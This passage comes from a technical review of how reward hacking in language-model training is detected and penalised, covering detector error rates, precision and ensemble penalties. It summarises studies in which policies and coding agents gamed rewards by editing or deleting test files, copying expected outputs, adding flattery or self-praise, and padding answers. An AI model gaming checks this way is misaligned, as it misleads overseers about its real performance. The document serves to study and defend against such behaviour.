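Testing a flag only on answers with high proxy reward helps prevent it from getting credit for repeating that reward. Suppose exploits average 2 points of proxy reward and genuine improvements average 1, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A signal that repeats the proxy reward then has an AUROC of 0.76, although it adds no information. Among exploits and improvements with equal proxy rewards, its AUROC falls to 0.5. Exploits and improvements above a single cutoff can still differ in average proxy reward, so the safest comparison is within narrow bands of proxy reward.

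Testing copies of the policy from several points in training matters because genuine improvements drift further from the reference model over time, so a threshold set on reference answers flags a growing share of those improvements. Suppose a signal has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on reference answers, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. The averages below are invented, and the standard deviation stays at 1.

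| Point in training | Average signal on genuine improvements | Share marked |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 3% |
| Middle | 1.0 | 9% |
| Late | 2.0 | 37% |

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, come close to this design. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on scores from a language-model judge with a written rubric. The proxy reward added a bonus of 0.5 whenever another judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The team recorded the score without the bonus separately, which let them track how common the feature became among high-scoring answers at each step. In six of eight runs the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478, so checkpoints that suit one run would miss the change in another. The two runs without exploitation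 are useful controls, because an alarm about the bonus feature there is probably false.

An answer could have the feature without being an exploit. In the first 60 steps, the odds that an answer had the feature were 0.53 to 1.09 times as high among successful answers as among unsuccessful ones. The ratio was between 0.9 and 1.1 in three of the six runs, so even a flag that recognized the feature perfectly would have marked successful and unsuccessful answers at about the same rate there.

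Evaluations should report the number of answers in each group because genuine improvements can be scarce. If a flag marks none of $n$ genuine improvements, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Thirty genuine improvements with no false alarms therefore rule out only rates above about 10%.

### How common exploits are

Precision depends on the false positive rate $f$, the share of exploits caught $t$, and the share of high-scoring answers that are exploits $p$:

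$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Take a flag that catches 80% of exploits and misfires on 10% of good answers, and apply it to 1,000 high-scoring answers.

| Exploits among the 1,000 | Exploits caught | Good answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 100 (10%) | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 500 (50%) | 400 | 50 | 89% |

With 2% exploits, a developer who discards every flagged answer loses about six good answers for each exploit removed.

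All three shares are plausible. Bukharin and colleagues classed under 3% of answers as exploits by their strict rule, even after training for three times the optimal length. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found far higher rates in models that answer questions about images. Their lowest rate was 11.9%, for a 32-billion-parameter model whose reward compared answers with reference answers. The rate reached 48.1% for a 2-billion-parameter model when the reward scored only the structure of the output and strongly favored refusals. At those two rates, the flag in the table would have a precision of 52% and 88%, respectively.

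These rates cover all of a policy's answers. Yao and colleagues also computed the share of exploits among only those answers whose proxy reward was higher than that of the SFT model's answer to the same question. In several settings that share exceeded the overall rate, so selecting answers with a high proxy reward also selected for exploits.

Once a test has measured $t$ and $f$, a developer can estimate $p$ on new answers without further labels. If the flag fires on a share $q$ of the answers, then $p = (q-f)/(t-f)$. With the flag above, 17% flagged implies 10% exploits. But the estimate is sensitive to changes in $f$. If the false positive rate has risen from 10% to 14% since the test, the same 17% implies only about 5% exploits.

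### A detector built on a reward model's features

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports false positive rates for a detector called the Auditor, a small neural network that takes the reward model's internal features for an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is genuine. Its examples of genuine answers were the preferred answers in the original human comparisons, which the team also checked against task metrics. Its examples of exploits came from a language model, which trained in alternation with the Auditor to find high-scoring answers that the Auditor would classify as genuine.

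No person labeled the exploits. The team selected them with the score

$$S = (1-C)\,G.$$

$G$ is how far the new answer's proxy reward exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the gap in proxy reward between the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ compares directions in the reward model's feature space. It is 1 if the new answer differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does, and near 0 if it differs in an unrelated direction.

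Suppose the rejected answer scores 0, the preferred one 1.0 and a new one 1.6, so $G = 0.6$. If $C = 0.9$, then $S = 0.06$ and the new answer looks sound. If $C = 0.1$, then $S = 0.54$ and it looks like an exploit. The finger-test answer about dense bread could easily have a low $C$, because it would beat the preferred answer in a way that no labeler had compared. The Auditor would then learn to treat that answer as an exploit.

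The team tested the Auditor on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with proxy rewards above 0.85. The two groups were well matched, with average proxy rewards of 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits. The Auditor assigned an average probability of 0.89 to genuine answers and 0.21 to exploits. GPT-4, given only the text, assigned 0.78 and 0.34.

Training multiplies the proxy reward by the Auditor's probability raised to a power $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 2$, an answer with a probability of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with 0.21 keeps 4%. The table gives the results for the Llama-3.1-8B model.

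| Task | False positive rate | Exploits missed | Reward kept by genuine answers | Reward kept by exploits | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user (sycophancy) | 6.8% | 8.6% | 81.8% | 6.1% | 0.82 |
| Excess length | 4.4% | 6.8% | 78.8% | 5.4% | 0.79 |
| Gaming code tests | 5.6% | 5.2% | 80.5% | 7.3% | 0.84 |

(The paper does not define which class counts as positive in these error rates. If it is the genuine answers, as in the Auditor's training, the false alarms are in the "missed" column instead and run from 5.2% to 8.6%.)

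The main weakness of the test is its source of good answers. Beigi and colleagues took them from the preference data, not from a policy in training, so they resemble the answers that the reward model and the Auditor learned from. The test therefore largely lacks new kinds of good answers, which are the most likely to be wrongly flagged as exploits. Such answers may also have been hard to collect. Among the high-reward answers that the team plotted, 32 were genuine and 74 were exploits for sycophancy, 10 and 109 for length, and 2 and 303 for code. Two genuine code answers are too few to estimate a false positive rate.

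The error rates also do not fit the AUROC values. A flag that catches a share $t$ of exploits and passes a share $s$ of genuine answers must have an AUROC of at least $t \times s$, because every caught exploit ranks as more suspect than every genuine answer that passed. For sycophancy that minimum is 0.914 × 0.932, or 0.85, but the reported AUROC is 0.82. The other two tasks show larger gaps. The two sets of figures must therefore come from different answers, and the error rates probably come from an easier set. With an AUROC of 0.82, a flag that catches 91.4% of exploits must also mark at least 10% of genuine answers, and about half of them if both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal variance.

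Increasing the gating strength $\gamma$ improved results up to $\gamma = 2$ for sycophancy and length and $\gamma = 3$ for code. Beyond that, exploits kept falling, but results worsened as the gate began to suppress genuine behavior too. At $\gamma = 6$, an answer that the Auditor gives a 0.89 probability of being genuine keeps only 50% of its reward, and one at 0.5 keeps under 2%. Even at the best settings, the rank correlation between proxy reward and gated reward among genuine answers was only 0.58 to 0.75, so the gate changed which genuine answers earned the most.

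### Coding agents and alarms checked by hand

Programming tasks allow a closer check, because people can read a flagged program and see what it does. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested coding agents on 154 hard contest problems. Each agent's folder contained the problem, a file of test cases and a script to run them, so the agent could cheat by copying the expected outputs or editing the tests. The team held back 30% of the test cases, up to 10 per problem. A program that passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one counted as a suspected hack. The visible tests serve as the proxy reward.

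The main test covered three products with models from 2025: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Fourteen programs passed only the visible tests, and the team read them all. Seven were hacks, and three were heuristics, which give the right output on likely inputs without solving the general problem. The other four were honest attempts, but three were too slow and one missed an unusual case.

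Splitting the fourteen problems by type shows the effect of hack frequency. Nine were ambiguous, meaning that their tests rejected some valid outputs or contradicted the problem statement.

| Problems | Runs | Programs flagged | Hacks | Heuristics | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | 435 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 27 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

On unambiguous problems, the held-out tests flagged 4 of the 262 honest programs that passed the visible tests, a false positive rate of 1.5%, but only two of the nine flagged programs were hacks. On ambiguous problems, where agents cheated much more often, every flagged program was a hack.

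Whether the four honest programs are false alarms depends on how an exploit is defined. They passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, so the visible tests overrated them, and they are exploits under a definition that compares proxy with gold. Gabor and colleagues classify a program by how the agent tried to pass, so the four are not exploits by their standard. In the opposite case, Gemini CLI deleted the test files in five runs and edited the test script in another, which set off a check for changed files, but all six programs were correct.

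A language-model judge did better than the held-out tests. The judge, GPT-5, saw only the problem and the final program. Across 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, it raised 3 false alarms (about 1%) and missed 2 of 12 hacks. The true miss rate may be higher, since the team read few of the programs that no detector had flagged.

Gabor and colleagues compare these figures with results on more complex tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's judge had the same miss rate but a false positive rate of 4.6%. METR also found hacks in 18 of 789 runs by GPT-5. If the judge had the same error rates on those runs, it would catch 15 hacks and wrongly flag about 35 clean runs, so only 30% of its alarms would be right.

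### Language models as detectors

Developers can flag reward hacking with a language-model judge, which needs no new human labels. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six such judges on 5,021 transcripts from six public datasets, with reward hacking in about half of the transcripts. Each judge read a transcript and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that it contained reward hacking. At a threshold of 50, the false positive rates were as follows.

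| Detector | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2.2% | 0.960 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3.5% | 0.962 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.4% | 0.936 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (five datasets only) | 9.4% | 0.960 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 35.3% | 0.817 |

Grok and Gemini have the same AUROC, but Grok raises four times as many false alarms. GPT-5 Nano gives high scores to many clean transcripts, so a higher threshold would reduce its false alarms, but choosing that threshold requires labeled examples.

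The four strongest detectors that covered all six datasets were 11 to 16 points less accurate on the two made up of long agent transcripts. Most of the loss came from missed hacks, as catch rates were 25 to 28 points lower. The false positive rates implied by the published figures were slightly lower on those two datasets for three of the detectors and about 7 points higher for Qwen.

The clean transcripts in this benchmark are mostly honest attempts at the same kinds of tasks. Quan and colleagues did not select them for high proxy reward or check that they were better than a reference model's answers, so the false positive rates describe honest answers in general and not genuine improvements.

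The choice of clean examples can change a detector's apparent quality. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small network on labelled records of agents carrying out tasks on a command line, so their detector is not label-free. It caught 83% of hacks at a false positive rate of 5%. The test records included runs whose prompt told the agent to hack but which did not end in a rewarded hack.

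Belenky and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 as a judge, and it caught 71% of the hacks at the same false-alarm rate, but they left those 248 runs out of its test. The judge's median suspicion was 0.94 on the 248 runs and 0.05 on the 219 ordinary runs. With all 467 runs included, any threshold up to 0.94 flags at least 124 runs without a successful hack, or 27%. Belenky and colleagues argue that the judge was right to react to the hostile instructions in the 248 records, but a developer who acts on the alarms would still act on many runs without a successful hack. Some of these alarms may be correct, because the agent may have tried to hack and failed. In the full dataset, though, about half of the runs like the 248 solved the task legitimately.

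The next table shows the precision formula applied to five of these detectors. The catch rates for the two *RH-Detect* models follow from their accuracy and the share of hacks in the data. The detectors were tested on different data, so the table can't be used to rank them.

| Detector | Exploits caught | False positive rate | Precision at 2% exploits | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
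| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, from Quan and colleagues | 89% | 2.2% | 45% | 82% | 98% |
| METR's judge | 83% | 4.6% | 27% | 67% | 95% |
| Small network, from Belenky and colleagues | 83% | 5.0% | 25% | 65% | 94% |
| Auditor on sycophancy, from Beigi and colleagues | 91% | 6.8% | 22% | 60% | 93% |
| GPT-5 Nano, from Quan and colleagues | 85% | 35.3% | 5% | 21% | 71% |

At 2% exploits, fewer than half of the alarms are right for every detector in the table.

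### Code and agents compared with open-ended answers

A hack in code usually leaves visible evidence, such as a list of copied outputs or an edited test file. The padded bread answer is ordinary text with no such evidence, and the reward model simply rates it higher than people do. A judge can therefore recognize it as an exploit only by estimating people's preferences, which the reward model has already done incorrectly.

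The *RH-Detect* results on writing tasks may be too encouraging. The stronger detectors were right on 91% to 95% of transcripts about gaming an output's style, but the prompts in the benchmark's largest dataset (2,046 of the 5,021 transcripts) state the metric to be gamed. In one example, the task is to write a recommendation letter, and the score depends partly on how often positive words occur. A detector that reads this prompt can tell which trick to look for. It would not have that help in detecting a reward model's hidden bias, such as a preference for bold headings, because the prompt would not mention it.

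Agent records also contain more evidence than a single answer, including the agent's written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed the reasoning from the records, the share of hacks caught at a 5% false positive rate fell from 83% to 9%. Training a new network on records without reasoning raised it only to 23%. Actions alone gave a weak signal, and a chat answer often comes with neither actions nor reasoning.

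The gold standard is also easier to obtain in code, because developers can run a program against more tests, whereas someone has to judge an open-ended answer. The low false positive rates measured on code are probably a best case for chat.

### When the gold standard is wrong

A measured false positive rate is only as accurate as its labels, and the effect of wrong labels depends on which answers are mislabeled. Suppose a flag catches 80% of exploits and marks 5% of genuine improvements, and a test uses 500 of each, but 50 of the exploits are mislabeled as genuine in the gold standard.

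| Exploits that the gold standard passes | Measured false positive rate | Measured share of exploits caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 80% |
| 50 at random | 11.8% | 80% |
| 50 that the flag also misses | 4.5% | 89% |

Random errors in the gold preferences make a good flag's false alarm rate look more than twice as high as it is. Errors that the flag shares make it look better than it is, and the test results don't show this. Shared errors are likely for exploits such as long lists.

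**Larger reward models.** When the gold model also labeled the proxy's training data, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, its scores are correct by definition but are weak evidence of what people prefer. Otherwise, a larger reward model only estimates human preference, and it may share the proxy's errors if it was trained on the same comparisons, as the first evaluator used by Eisenstein and colleagues seems to have been.

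Yao and colleagues used a 235-billion-parameter language model as their judge and caution that it is not a perfect ground truth. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following benchmark, against 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. But the policy trained with the bonus scored higher on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, with 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge favored the self-praise the policy had learned.

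Judges also disagree with one another. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, had a Claude judge and a GPT judge label the same runs. Their agreement ranged from 87% to 98%, depending on the agent. For the agent with the lowest agreement, they split on 23 of 180 runs. One judge must be wrong in each split, so their average error rate on that agent's runs was at least 6.4%, higher than most of the false positive rates that researchers report for detectors. Agreement does not prove accuracy, since two judges can make the same mistake.

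Tests can also fail as a gold standard. In *EvilGenie*, nine of the 154 problems had tests that rejected valid outputs or broke the problem's rules, and three of Claude Code's heuristic programs passed both the visible and the held-out tests.

Human judgments are the standard that other gold preferences approximate, although people also favor well-formatted answers. Replacing human judges with a model can change the result completely, as it did for one of the reward models that Bukharin and colleagues attacked.

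Having people review only the answers on which the flag and the judge disagree saves human labels but biases the test in the flag's favor, because correcting the judge's label on those answers can only turn a disagreement into an agreement. The review should also include a random sample of the answers on which the two agree, since padding that both missed would turn up only there. Reviewers should not know which answers the flag marked.

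### No comparison of the signals on the same answers

No published study appears to have measured ensemble disagreement, reference probability, feature outliers and surface rules on the same policy outputs against one gold standard. The closest studies compare signals of a single type. *RewardUQ* and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) both compare ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. In the second, dropout, ensembles and methods that attach an error range to each score generally selected more reliable predictions than random choice did. However, their ranking varied by dataset and metric, and the test covered errors in predicted scores, not exploits by a policy.

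Beigi and colleagues ran several defenses on the same tasks, but they compared the trained policies, not the flags. With Llama-3.1-8B, training without a defense raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 34.1% to 67.6%. The rate was 53.8% with a KL penalty, 49.8% with an average of several reward models, and 43.7% with InfoRM. Helpfulness scores fell from 79.2 without a defense to 70.1, 66.9 and 65.2, respectively. Some of that loss may come from penalties on good answers, but these scores are not enough to separate it from other effects of the changed reward. Comparing the flags directly would require running each signal on the same high-scoring answers, and the 32 genuine answers that Beigi and colleagues plotted for sycophancy would be too few.

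## What happens when a flag becomes a penalty

A test on saved answers measures how often a flag is wrong about those answers. When the flag also lowers the reward during training, the policy learns to write fewer answers that trigger it and more high-scoring answers that don't, so the error rates from the test no longer describe the policy's answers.

### Four forms of penalty

Developers turn a signal into a penalty in four main ways:

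- They subtract it from the reward, as the KL penalty and the feature-distance penalty of Miao and colleagues do. With an ensemble, they usually subtract a multiple of the variance of the members' scores, $u^2$, or of the standard deviation, $u$.
- They use the lowest score in the ensemble as the reward.
- They multiply the reward by a confidence, as Beigi and colleagues do with their Auditor's probability. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) uses this form for a model that names emotions. The model had learned to list many emotion words, because extra words could only raise its score, so its reward now includes a factor that penalizes long lists.
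- They cap the reward of a flagged answer or discard the answer. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), a model that earned reward for longer reasoning sometimes filled the space with line breaks. The team gave zero reward to any output with more than five line breaks in a row.

The effect of multiplying or capping a flagged answer's reward depends on where zero lies, and a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. If the answers to a prompt score around −3, giving a flagged answer 0 makes it the best of its group. Multiplying a score of −2 by a confidence of 0.5 raises it to −1. Developers can avoid both errors by centring scores on the reference model's answers and never letting a flag raise a score. Discarding a flagged answer is milder than capping its reward, because a discarded answer doesn't push the policy in either direction.

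### Which exploit survives

Suppose three reward models score three answers to one prompt. Exploit A gets 6, 2 and 1, exploit B gets 3, 3 and 3, and a good answer gets 2, 2.5 and 1.5. The standard deviations are 2.6, 0 and 0.5.

| Reward for training | Exploit A | Exploit B | Good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Average minus half the variance | −0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
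| Lowest score | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Average divided by (1 + variance) | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Average, but 0 if the standard deviation exceeds 1 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Every penalty moves exploit A from joint first to last but leaves exploit B on top, because the three models overrate exploit B equally and their scores have no spread. The good answer rises to second place, but the policy still gets the highest reward by writing exploit B.

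The penalty can leave the total probability of exploits almost unchanged. Suppose the reference model gives the three answers equal probability and the KL penalty has a weight of 1. The formula for the optimal policy then gives each exploit a probability of 42% and the good answer 16% when the policy is trained on the average. Subtracting one standard deviation cuts exploit A to 5% but raises exploit B to 77%. The combined probability of the exploits falls only from 84% to 83%, so the good answer gains less than two percentage points.

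The penalty could still be worthwhile if exploit A is much worse than exploit B. If A has the gold reward of the scrambled answer (−3.0), B that of the padded one (−0.6) and the good answer that of the finger-test one (+1.8), the penalty raises the policy's average gold reward from −1.2 to −0.3. The reference model averages −0.6 on these three answers, so the policy ends up worse than the reference model when trained on the plain average and better when trained with the penalty.

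*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that different ways of combining evaluators are vulnerable to different errors. Averaging their scores is vulnerable to a large mistake by one model, while taking the minimum is vulnerable to a mistake that all the models make.

### The early evidence for ensemble penalties

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first systematic study of these penalties in RLHF. They followed the gold-and-proxy design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In half of the experiments they flipped 25% of the preference labels at random, because human labelers often disagree about that much.

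Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the minimum (worst-case optimization), and the average minus $\lambda$ times the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimization). They tested each with best-of-$n$ sampling, up to $n = 12{,}500$, and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

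In best-of-$n$ sampling, neither conservative method overoptimized, even with flipped labels, but the plain average did when the labels were flipped. For 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles improved final gold reward over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with flipped ones.

Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. The conservative methods reduced it but removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A KL penalty alone needed a weight of 0.2 to remove it, which lowered gold reward considerably. Ensembles of four or five members worked about equally well, and ensembles of three did worse.

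These results are a best case in one respect, because random flips favor no particular kind of answer. People's mistakes are often biased in the same direction and lead to exploits like B, which Eisenstein and colleagues found when they trained on human preferences.

### Problems with subtracting the variance

The three methods are special cases of one formula, according to Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They imagine an adversary that shifts weight toward the ensemble's lowest scores and pays a KL cost for doing so. The resulting reward is

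$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-r_k/\beta}\Big),$$

where a small $\beta$ makes the adversary stronger. A very large $\beta$ gives the average and a very small one gives the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes the average minus the variance divided by $2\beta$.

Real ensembles have few members, and their scores may be far from normally distributed. For exploit A, the exact formula gives 1.8 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.1 at $\beta = 0.1$. The variance version gives −0.5 and −32, although no model scored the answer below 1. Hahami and colleagues note this excessive penalty but still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because the mean and variance are easier to estimate than the full distribution.

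Even the variance is hard to estimate from five models, with a typical relative error of 71%. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the penalty is 10 times the variance. For a good answer with a true variance of 0.25, the estimation error alone would typically move the reward up or down by about 1.8 points. The paper is theoretical and reports no training runs.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured the probability that training makes the policy worse than the reference model. Their first test used simulated choices among 50 to 1,000 answers, with known rewards and normally distributed errors. With 100 answers, ordinary training made the policy worse 19% of the time. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance gave 20%, and subtracting the full variance gave 33%.

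In this simulation, a noisy score is as likely to be too low as too high. Suppose the reference average is 0 and a good answer has a true reward of 1 and an error variance of 4. Subtracting the variance gives the answer an expected score of −3, so training pushes the policy away from it. Dividing by the variance gives an expected score of 0.25, so training still pushes the policy toward the answer, but less strongly.

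Banerjee and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline for the prompt and divide by the variance. They tested this with PPO on two language models, using an ensemble of 20 reward models and a separate reward model as the gold standard. The radius in the table is how far the policy may move from the reference model, and the other columns give the chance that the policy ends up worse than that model.

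| Policy | Radius | Ordinary reward | Minus 0.1 × variance | Divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.5 | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8 | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

Subtracting a tenth of the variance made almost no difference, and dividing by it helped greatly on the larger model. But the effect of the 0.1 weight depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the average and quadruples the variance. A weight that suits one ensemble can therefore be too weak or too strong for another.

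Division does not solve the problem of shared mistakes and may make it worse. If exploit B's scores have a small spread (3.2, 3.0 and 2.8), Banerjee and colleagues' formula gives exploit B +3.4, exploit A about 0 and the good answer −3.5. The models score the good answer below B fairly consistently, so training pushes the policy away from the good answer harder than from exploit A.

Penalizing answers one at a time also leads to what Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, describe as excessive pessimism. Suppose the weight on one feature could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, and two answers have values of 2 and −2 on that feature. Assuming the worst weight for each answer separately lowers both scores by one point. But no single weight lowers both scores, and a policy that writes the two answers equally often loses nothing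 on average. Zhang and colleagues instead look for the worst reward function for the policy as a whole. They prove that this is less conservative and report better policies on dialogue and summarization.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and New York University, proposes using uncertainty about the reward to keep a policy's answers diverse. The method draws several answers and several reward functions, and rewards the policy for having at least one good answer under each function. This could preserve an answer like the finger-test one, which some reward models score highly and others don't. It could also preserve exploit A, since the first model gives it the highest score of all.

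### Evaluators that endorse the same mistake

Using evaluators from different developers should reduce shared errors, but *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) shows that it may not reduce them enough. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on school mathematics problems. A language model read each solution and was asked, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

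At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the true answers. With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Most evaluators rewarded the same empty justifications.

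The reward had no variance penalty, but it averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities, which already lowers the reward when they disagree. If three evaluators give a solution a 99% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, the plain average is about 75%, but the average logarithm is −1.16, which corresponds to 31%. The policy still found solutions that earned high rewards, so there was probably little disagreement left to penalize.

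### From one exploit to another

A penalty on one feature can increase the policy's use of another. Suppose a reward model gives weights of 0.6 to quality, 0.7 to length and 0.4 to flattery, and the three features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 in the reference model's answers. The policy with the highest expected reward at a KL divergence of 2 from the reference model increases each feature in proportion to its weight: quality by 1.2 standard deviations, length by 1.4 and flattery by 0.8. If a penalty cancels the reward for length, the best policy at the same divergence increases quality by 1.7 and flattery by 1.1, so its answers are both better and more flattering than they were without the penalty.

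Retraining the reward model to ignore length can have a stronger effect. If flattering answers in the preference data also tend to be long, the retrained model may shift some of the reward it gave for length to flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies flattery (sycophancy) and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be affected this way by a correction for length.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) measured such a shift most directly in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter language model to write a counselor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model that had learned from psychologists' preferences. They also trained it to write short stories. They used separate benchmarks, graded by a language model, as a proxy for true quality.

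Their method, Dynalize, updates the penalties as training goes on:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers, with a label for each that shows whether its score was above or below its group's average.
2. It describes a bad habit that appears in the higher-scoring answers, and the description becomes a new penalty. Each round adds at most one.
3. A smaller model checks every answer against all active penalties, and each match costs 0.5 points of reward.
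4. A penalty expires when none of the sampled answers trigger it.

Without the penalties, the share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. At the end of training, over 90% of replies showed at least one of the habits on the list. Replies averaged fewer than two habits with the penalties, compared with more than four without them.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to fix the reward model itself. To its original 30,000 training pairs they added about 15,000 in which the rejected answer was a penalized one, and they trained a new policy against the resulting reward model. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and the language model found mostly different habits than before. The new reward model's accuracy on test comparisons was 78.6%, almost the same as the original's 78.5%, so the usual accuracy check did not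 detect the change.

The two lists may differ partly because the language model that writes them could describe different habits in two runs against the same reward model. A separate run against the original reward model, with several turns of simulated conversation, produced a list that only partly matched the first. The renewed fall in the benchmark score is better evidence, because it shows that correcting the known faults did not stop overoptimization.

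### What a false alarm costs during training

A false alarm can weaken the push toward a good answer or reverse it, depending on the size of the penalty. Suppose the finger-test answer gets a reward of 1.6 and the other three answers in its group get 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Many current training methods compare each answer's reward with the group's average, here 0.8, so the finger-test answer gets a push of +0.8. A penalty of 1 point lowers both its reward and the average, which reduces the push to +0.05. A penalty of 2 points turns the push into −0.7.

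As the policy writes fewer finger-test answers, fewer reach the logs, and the flag appears to make fewer false alarms, which makes the mistake harder to see. A false positive rate measured on answers from a policy trained under the penalty will therefore be too low. Measuring it accurately requires answers from a run without the penalty.

Using flagged answers as negative examples for the reward model, as Bukharin and colleagues did, makes the effect of a wrong flag last longer. Suppose the old data contain 1,000 comparisons of padded and plain answers, and labelers preferred the padded one in 600. Adding 20 pairs that reject padding lowers its win rate only from 60% to 59%. But if the old data contain no finger-test answers, 20 pairs that wrongly reject them are the reward model's only data on such answers. The new pairs therefore barely change how the model scores familiar exploits, but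 they determine how it scores new kinds of answers, where false alarms are most likely.

Missed exploits can cause the opposite error. Baldo and colleagues chose the preferred answers from those that triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model. An exploit that nobody had described would pass both tests, and the new reward model would learn to prefer it.

Correcting a reward model for length can make it less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites 2025 experiments by Bu and colleagues that tested two corrections, balancing the lengths in the preference data and giving the reward model a separate output for length, as *ODIN* does. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people prefer the longer answer.

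### Keeping a penalty from backfiring

Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, so developers can keep one signal out of training and use it only as a check. Coste and colleagues found that the variance among the ensemble's members grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the ensemble's average with flipped labels, but only by about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. The penalty had probably removed some exploits, but a developer watching the variance could no longer tell whether the policy had moved toward good answers or toward answers like exploit B.

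Training can also change a signal that is not part of the reward. In Baldo and colleagues' story-writing runs, the reward model scored only the finished story, yet without penalties the share of reasoning traces that named the online forum behind the prompts grew from 1% to 59%. Anyone who uses the reasoning as an independent check should therefore test whether it has changed along with the answers. A check also becomes less independent when developers use it to choose among many runs. Measurement noise alone will make the best-scoring of 20 equally good runs look almost two standard deviations better than it is.

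Refreshing the detector has the best direct evidence, which comes from Dynalize. The table gives its benchmark scores, where "Late" is the average over steps 150 to 200.

| Task | Reward model alone, best | Reward model alone, late | Dynalize, best | Dynalize, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling (scale of 1 to 6) | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Story writing (scale of 0 to 100) | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

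The model that wrote the penalties also graded the benchmarks, which could have favored Dynalize. Two other language models graded the same counseling conversations and found a gap at least as large. Scores with Dynalize still fell slightly after their peak, so refreshing the penalties slowed the decline but didn't fully prevent it. The method can't act on a habit until the habit appears in several answers. Baldo and colleagues do not report how often the method penalized good replies, and some of the listed habits, such as reassuring a patient that an exercise needn't be done perfectly, could be right for some patients.

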